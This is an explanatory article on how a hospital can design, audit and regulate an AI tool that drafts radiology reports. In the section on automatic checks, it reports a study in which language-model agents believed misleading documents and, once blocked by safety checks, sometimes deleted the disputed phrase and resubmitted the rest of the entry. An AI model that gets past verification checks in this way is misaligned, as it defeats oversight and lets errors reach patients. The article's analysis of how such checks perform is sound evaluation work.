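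Rewriting could also help a radiologist catch errors. To put a sentence into her own words, she has to think about what it claims, and she may look at the image again before she commits to it. If so, she might check less when a personalised draft needs no rewriting. But if wording mainly distracts her, the same draft would leave her more attention for the scan. Researchers could test this by planting the same omissions in drafts written in each radiologist's own style and in a colleague's, then counting how many she catches in each.

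## Designing and supervising a drafting tool

A hospital that buys a drafting tool must decide how and when its radiologists see the drafts, then check whether they catch the errors. Eastfield, an invented hospital, illustrates both tasks. Its two departments, A and B, report chest radiographs at different sites. In the first month, each receives 1,000 prose drafts from the same system, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, though nobody there knows yet how many are wrong.

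### Two departments with the same acceptance rate

Each department signs 560 drafts unchanged, so the hospital's monthly statistics give both an acceptance rate of 56%.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts signed unchanged | 540 of 900 | 500 of 900 |
| Wrong drafts signed unchanged | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 56% | 56% |
| Share of unchanged reports that are wrong | 3.6% | 10.7% |

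Department B signs three times as many wrong drafts as department A. It also changes more of the correct ones (400, compared with 360), so its radiologists may feel that they are checking thoroughly. These figures assume that a radiologist who changes a wrong draft always removes the error. She may only shorten a sentence, so an audit should cover edited reports too. An acceptance target would make things worse. If Eastfield asked for 70%, department B could meet the target by signing another 140 drafts without reading them.

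To compare the departments properly, Eastfield needs a second radiologist to read the images for a random sample of the reports signed unchanged. This reader should not see the draft, the signed report or the name of the department. If the second reading differs from the signed report, a third radiologist decides which is right, using a later CT scan if the patient had one. With a large enough sample, the audit would find errors in about 3.6% of department A's unchanged reports and 10.7% of department B's.

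An audit needs many reports to show that departments A and B have different error rates. A sample of 100 reports from each should contain about four errors from A and 11 from B, but the difference would reach statistical significance only about half the time. With 200 from each, it would reach significance about four times in five. At two minutes a reading, those 400 reports would take a radiologist more than 13 hours. If the true rates were 1% and 3%, the audit would need nearly 800 reports from each department for the same four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

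Judging one radiologist this way is even harder. If the second reader finds no errors in 50 of her reports, her true error rate could still be 6%, which is higher than department A's average.

Skipping the third radiologist would save time but make the result less accurate, because reviewers often disagree, as they did in the study by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Suppose Eastfield's second reader catches every real error but also wrongly disputes 5% of the correct reports. The measured error rates would then be 8.4% for department A and 15.2% for department B, making B look less than twice as bad as A.

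### What to log

An audit of this size might run twice a year. Between audits, Eastfield has to rely on what its software records.

| Record | Use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts offered but not opened, or opened and deleted | Shows where radiologists avoid the tool | The drafts may have been good |
| The draft, the signed report and the versions between them | Shows whether the radiologist restyled the draft or changed its content | The change may have been wrong |
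| Time with the image viewer and the report window active | Picks out reports signed with hardly any time on the images | A radiologist with two screens can study a scan while the report window is active |
| Addenda and later scans | Shows some of the errors that reached the patient's record | Misses errors that nobody noticed |

The log should also store the version of the model and the radiologist's settings, because a software update can change the drafts overnight.

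In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the ACR lists measures for AI in live use, including missed critical findings, near-misses that users notice and override, and how often the AI's output agrees with the final report. The agreement rate alone would not distinguish Eastfield's departments. Override counts might even mislead. Department A overrides 80 wrong drafts and department B only 40, so someone who did not know that each had received 100 wrong drafts could conclude that department B had the better AI.

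### Sorting style edits from content edits

Eastfield cannot have a person read every edit, so it needs software to sort most of them. A program can turn the draft and the signed report into two lists of findings, recording each finding's side, size, certainty and change since the last scan. It files the edit under style if the lists match and under content if they differ. This is more useful than the word error rate, but it still misclassifies some edits in predictable ways.

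| Draft | Signed report | Likely automatic result | What a person might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mild cardiomegaly." | "The heart is mildly enlarged." | Style | The meaning is the same |
| "Possible consolidation at the left base." | "Consolidation at the left base." | Style, if the program ignores certainty | The doctor may now start antibiotics |
| "No pleural effusion." | Sentence deleted | Content | The radiologist may just leave out normal findings |
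| "Nodule in the right upper lobe." | "Nodule in the right upper lobe, unchanged since 2023." | Content | The draft was correct, and the radiologist added something useful |

The second row is the dangerous one, because an edit that changes the meaning is sorted with the style edits, which nobody reads. Eastfield should therefore set the program to send doubtful edits to a person, even though this means more reading, and have someone check a random sample of the edits sorted as style.

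Some disagreement will remain whatever the software does, because the people who check it disagree with each other on some questions, as they did about changes to technical descriptions in Verdone's study. It is better to count such edits separately than to force them into either category.

Even when correctly classified, a content edit may either correct the draft or delete a real finding, so the second reader should also review a sample of these edits. Eastfield could then estimate how many correct findings its radiologists delete, which the acceptance rate doesn't show.

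### Personal wording with fixed findings

Eastfield's radiologists mostly complain about wording, and the studies at Wisconsin and Moffitt suggest they would welcome shorter drafts in a familiar style. But Wisconsin's model sometimes changed a recommendation when only the physician's name had changed. To prevent this, Eastfield could separate the findings from the prose.

The system would first list the findings, then turn the list into sentences using the radiologist's settings for order, length and preferred terms. A program would then extract the findings from the finished text and compare them with the original list. If the two differed, the radiologist would get a plain version instead.

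At least one company, a2z Radiology AI, already sells the first half of this arrangement. According to its November 2026 statement, a2z-Drafter detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It passes a list of findings to the hospital's reporting system, which can build the draft from that list. The statement includes no evidence on whether radiologists edit such drafts less.

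Length is the hardest setting to make safe, because when a radiologist chooses "short", the tool may cut the adrenal nodule along with the filler. Eastfield's departments would have to agree on which findings every impression must keep. That negotiation would be much like the one in Cincinnati, but about content rather than phrasing.

Personalisation removes needless edits, but it may also give radiologists less reason to read drafts closely. Neither the Wisconsin nor the Moffitt study tested this, because no reader in either had to find a planted error before signing a report.

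Personalisation could save editing time but lead radiologists to sign more wrong reports. Suppose it lets department A sign 700 correct drafts unchanged instead of 540, but also 40 wrong ones instead of 20. If a style edit takes 15 seconds, the department saves 40 minutes a month and signs 20 more wrong reports, which the time saved doesn't come close to justifying. If the number of wrong reports stayed at 20, the time saving would have no such drawback. Deliberately leaving the wording bad would still be a crude safeguard, because a radiologist can fix a clumsy sentence without looking at the scan.

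### Before or after the radiologist's own reading

Eastfield could hide the draft until the radiologist has read the images. The main evidence for this is the British screening study, in which experienced readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its marks. A radiologist who has already noted a nodule that the draft omits at least has to decide whether to withdraw the finding.

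There is also a regulatory precedent for using AI output only after the radiologist's own reading. In May 2025 the FDA authorised Clairity's Allix5, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. According to Innolitics' *DEN240047* (2025), radiologists should consider its output only after they have finished interpreting the mammogram. They lose nothing by waiting for a risk score, because it answers a separate question, but a full draft can't save them dictation if it arrives after they have dictated the report.

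Reading the images before seeing the AI's output also protects less than one might expect. The Romanian residents saw their own earlier answers next to the AI's marks, and many of their changes still moved their answers further from the experts' verdict.

A compromise would be for the radiologist to tick the abnormalities she sees before the draft opens. The software would then highlight any differences between her list and the draft, such as a nodule that she ticked and the draft omitted. Ticking might take five seconds on a chest radiograph, which would leave most of the half-minute that Northwestern's radiologists saved. The comparison would not catch a finding that both she and the AI missed.

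If that proved too slow, Eastfield could ask for the ticks on a random tenth of cases. Comparing the ticks with the signed reports would show how often radiologists drop their own findings after seeing a draft. The order matters less when the tool drafts only the impression, because the radiologist has already dictated the findings.

### Sentences to edit or findings to confirm

Unlike a prose draft, a form can require a decision on each finding. It also makes the log much easier to interpret, since software doesn't have to infer the meaning of a changed sentence. The readers in Aachen were faster and agreed more closely with the expert panel when they used the AI-prefilled form.

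But the form also narrowed where those readers looked, and the radiologists in Singapore rarely added anything to their own form. A reader who has just clicked "agree" ten times may feel finished, even if the patient has a broken rib that the form has no field for.

Forms are easier to test before anyone uses them, because a company can check a fixed list of findings one at a time. Pranav Rajpurkar says a2z Radiology AI did this for all 182 of its findings, against criteria set in advance. The company's statement does not include the results. A free-text draft could mention thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. In a news report reposted in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), a developer named Blankemeier calls testing them all "infeasible".

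For chest radiographs, Eastfield could reasonably have the radiologist confirm or reject the few findings that can harm a patient within hours, such as a pneumothorax, and edit the rest as text. Keeping that list short matters, because radiologists who had to click through forty findings would soon do it out of habit.

### Marking uncertain statements

Marking the doubtful statements in a draft could help, because in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment the AI's advice did harm when the AI was uncertain. But the radiologists in that experiment were shown the AI's probabilities and used them badly, so marking statements may work no better.

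Marks also draw attention away from whatever is unmarked. Suppose Eastfield's radiologists catch 70% of wrong drafts. After the software starts marking uncertain drafts, they catch 90% of the wrong drafts it marks but only 50% of those it doesn't.

| Wrong drafts that the software marks | Errors missed in marked drafts | Errors missed in unmarked drafts | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before marking) | – | 30 | 30 |
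| 40 of 100 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| 60 of 100 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

On these assumptions, marking helps only if the software marks more than half of the wrong drafts. Eastfield can check this on old cases before any radiologist sees a mark.

The software can't mark a sentence for a finding the draft omits, but it could list findings the model nearly reported, for example "possible nodule, right upper lobe, not in the draft". The list would have to be short, or radiologists would stop reading it. The software should also show when it had no earlier scan for comparison, because a radiologist can't tell that from a fluent paragraph.

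### Automatic checks before signing

A program can also check the report when the radiologist signs it. The simplest checks look for contradictions, such as a left effusion in the findings and a right one in the impression. Mixed-up sides were among the most common corrections in Basel, so even crude rules would catch some errors. The check has to run on the final text because the radiologist may introduce an error while editing.

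Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested more ambitious checks in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, though not on radiologists. Six language models worked as agents, using software tools to complete tasks themselves. They wrote records of who had been told about a finding, drafts for meetings about cancer patients, and updates on follow-up scans, all for invented patients. In 43 of the 91 task versions, one document contained a misleading statement; for example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

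Each agent did every task under three conditions. In the first, the software checked only basics such as the agent's permissions and the patient's identity. The second added 11 fixed rules, such as that any cited report must exist and be current. The third also had another language model check whether the sources supported the entry's certainty, negation and timing. If a check blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise it twice.

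| | Basic checks | With rules | With rules and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Blocks | – | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that stopped a real error | – | 71 (36%) | 191 (32%) |

Across six agents, rules and a checking model together cut the average rate of serious errors by about a third, or 6.2 percentage points (plausible range 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and no single agent's improvement was statistically clear.

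The drawback was 404 unnecessary blocks in 546 tasks, or about three for every four tasks. An agent tries again when it is blocked, and the blocks did not detectably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly. But at that rate, a radiologist signing 80 reports a day would face about 60 false alarms and would probably start to dismiss them by reflex. Some of the problem may be easy to fix, because a single rule caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks when the rules ran without the checking model.

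Of the tasks in which the checks rightly blocked something, 24% still ended with a serious error, sometimes because the agent deleted the disputed phrase and resubmitted the rest of the entry. Agents had usually opened the misleading document and believed it. Giving two of the agents a stronger checking model did not reduce their errors further, which fits Eminovic and colleagues' view that the remaining errors looked well supported.

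Eastfield's drafts have the same weakness, but worse. A check that only compares one text with another will pass "The lungs are clear" if it appears in both the findings and the impression, whatever the image shows. Eastfield should probably start with a few rules about side, sex, dates and missing comparisons, count the false alarms, and leave the search for missed nodules to people or to a separate program that reads the images.

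### Planting errors in archived cases

Random audits find few errors because most signed reports are right. Eastfield can learn more per case by giving radiologists drafts it knows are wrong. It would take old radiographs with findings confirmed by a CT scan or later follow-up, plant an error in the draft report for each, and count how many errors the radiologists corrected.

Department A catches 80% of wrong drafts and department B only 40%. Eastfield would need only about 23 planted wrong drafts per department to show this difference as reliably as the audit of 200 reports from each. It would need more if some radiologists reviewed several of them, because repeated results from one person give less information than the same number from different people. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones, including omissions, because errors that are easier to spot would make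 both departments look safer than they are.

Eastfield must also keep the planted errors rare, because radiologists who expect many mistakes may check drafts differently. One planted error in every 100 drafts would barely change normal work. But at that rate, a radiologist who reads 50 drafts a day would see only about ten planted errors a month. If she caught eight, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Eastfield can use the test to compare departments within weeks, but would need many months to learn much about one radiologist.

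The tests could run in announced sessions or be hidden in the live worklist. Radiologists will be more careful in an announced session than in routine work late on a Friday. Hidden tests measure normal behaviour, but they take time from real patients, and a false report could end up in a patient's record. If Eastfield uses hidden tests, it should tell everyone in advance that they happen, and the software should intercept each test report when the radiologist signs it and reveal the error. The hospital could also use the test cases to evaluate its own design choices, by giving personalised drafts to a random half of the radiologists and comparing the errors each half catches.

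### Feedback, training and surveillance

A radiologist who overlooks an omission in a draft normally never hears about it, so her trust in the drafts can grow without good reason. Eastfield can correct this by showing her the case within a few days, with the image, the draft and the finding missing from both the draft and her final report. A specific case is more useful than a score, because ten cases are too few to measure her performance. She should also see correct findings that she deleted, or she will learn only to be more suspicious of the drafts.

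A resident who starts from AI drafts will also learn to structure reports from those drafts instead of from colleagues' work, and may never practise deciding what matters in an image without a draft. The attending can't easily tell whether the resident can do this, because the findings in a good report may have come from the AI.

Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, lists this loss of skill, or deskilling, among the main risks of relying uncritically on AI. The review concerns sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and it calls for training that keeps people able to work unaided. Eastfield could have residents report without drafts for their first year and one day a week after that. This would slow reporting somewhat, but the unaided days would also show whether the residents' skills were holding up.

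The log used to supervise the drafting tool records how long each radiologist looked at each patient's images. A manager could use it to rank people by speed, and a lawyer might want it after a missed cancer. Radiologists who fear either use may delete a harmless word so that no report counts as "accepted unchanged", or leave an image open while they answer an email. The log would then no longer be a reliable record of how they review drafts.

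Before it switches the log on, Eastfield should therefore set out in writing who may see what. Each radiologist's cases could be visible only to her and one colleague who reviews them, while managers see only departmental totals. The hospital could delete the detailed timings after a few months and rule out using them to set pay. It can't promise total secrecy, because a radiologist who repeatedly misses dangerous findings is a risk to patients, but it can say who will judge whether that is happening and how many cases they will base the judgment on. Cincinnati's shared bonus is a useful precedent for rewarding quality without ranking individuals.

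### What American rules require

In the United States, the legal requirements depend on whether the software analyses the image or only the radiologist's findings. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA guidance, 29 January 2026) gives the example of a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for such a program, as long as it bases the recommendation on clinical guidelines and a health professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. A program that also analyses the image to produce findings or measurements remains a device under FDA oversight.

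A tool that drafts only impressions can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review, but Eastfield's system, which writes from the radiograph, cannot. William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the new exemption for summaries reverses the agency's 2022 position. The guidance is not binding. The FDA also expects users to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, which it considers unlikely when a decision is urgent. An impression tool for suspected strokes might therefore fall outside the exemption.

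The guidance defines automation bias much as psychologists do, but its condition for summaries covers what a professional should do with the text. Department B's radiologists also review and finalise their drafts, yet they sign 60 wrong ones. A hospital can meet the condition without finding out how well its staff check drafts.

Companies are working towards approval of tools that read the images. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reports that Cognita's chest radiograph model was apparently the first generative model in radiology to receive this designation, which speeds up FDA review but does not authorise sale. Aidoc (2026) announced the same designation for its drafting tool in June and named automation bias as a known risk of such tools. In December, a2z Radiology AI (2026) said that the FDA had not cleared a2z-Drafter.

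The agency has also begun to ask how it should regulate generative devices. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that suggests assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, and monitoring them after release. It took comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. Eastfield therefore has no obligations under it yet.

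### What European rules require

If Eastfield were in the European Union, it could already buy a2z-Drafter, which is certified there as a Class IIb medical device. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most AI in medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

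These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The law firm CMS lists medical devices under the later date.

A system already in use by then may stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes, which could matter to public hospitals. Article 14 might therefore never apply to a drafting tool that a private hospital bought in 2027, although a model that companies update every few months is unlikely to keep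 its design for long.

The amendment also softened the Act's rule on training. Providers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Experiments have found that automation bias persists despite training and instructions, so Eastfield shouldn't expect a course on this bias to help much under either wording.

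Article 14 addresses the problem more directly than the American guidance does, because it requires the design to address over-reliance. But a provider could meet much of that requirement with an on-screen warning that makes radiologists aware of the tendency, and only an audit or a test with planted errors would show whether the warning helped them catch errors.

### What professional bodies ask for

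Who signs a report, and so takes responsibility for it, varies by country. According to Elnaeem's review, a physician signs the definitive ultrasound report in the United States, while trained sonographers in Britain can issue some reports on their own authority. The review found no framework that transfers any of that responsibility to software. It advises verifying every AI output during use, documenting what the AI contributed, and auditing the results afterwards. This advice is sensible, but it is one person's synthesis, and tired people are especially bad at following an instruction to verify everything.

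The ACR's ARCH-AI programme recognises departments that introduce AI safely, and its Assess-AI registry collects data on how AI models perform in practice. The ACR also takes part in the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists from many institutions evaluate draft reports. A registry could partly solve Eastfield's problem with sample size. If 20 hospitals agreed on what counts as an error and each audited 40 reports, they would have 800 between them.
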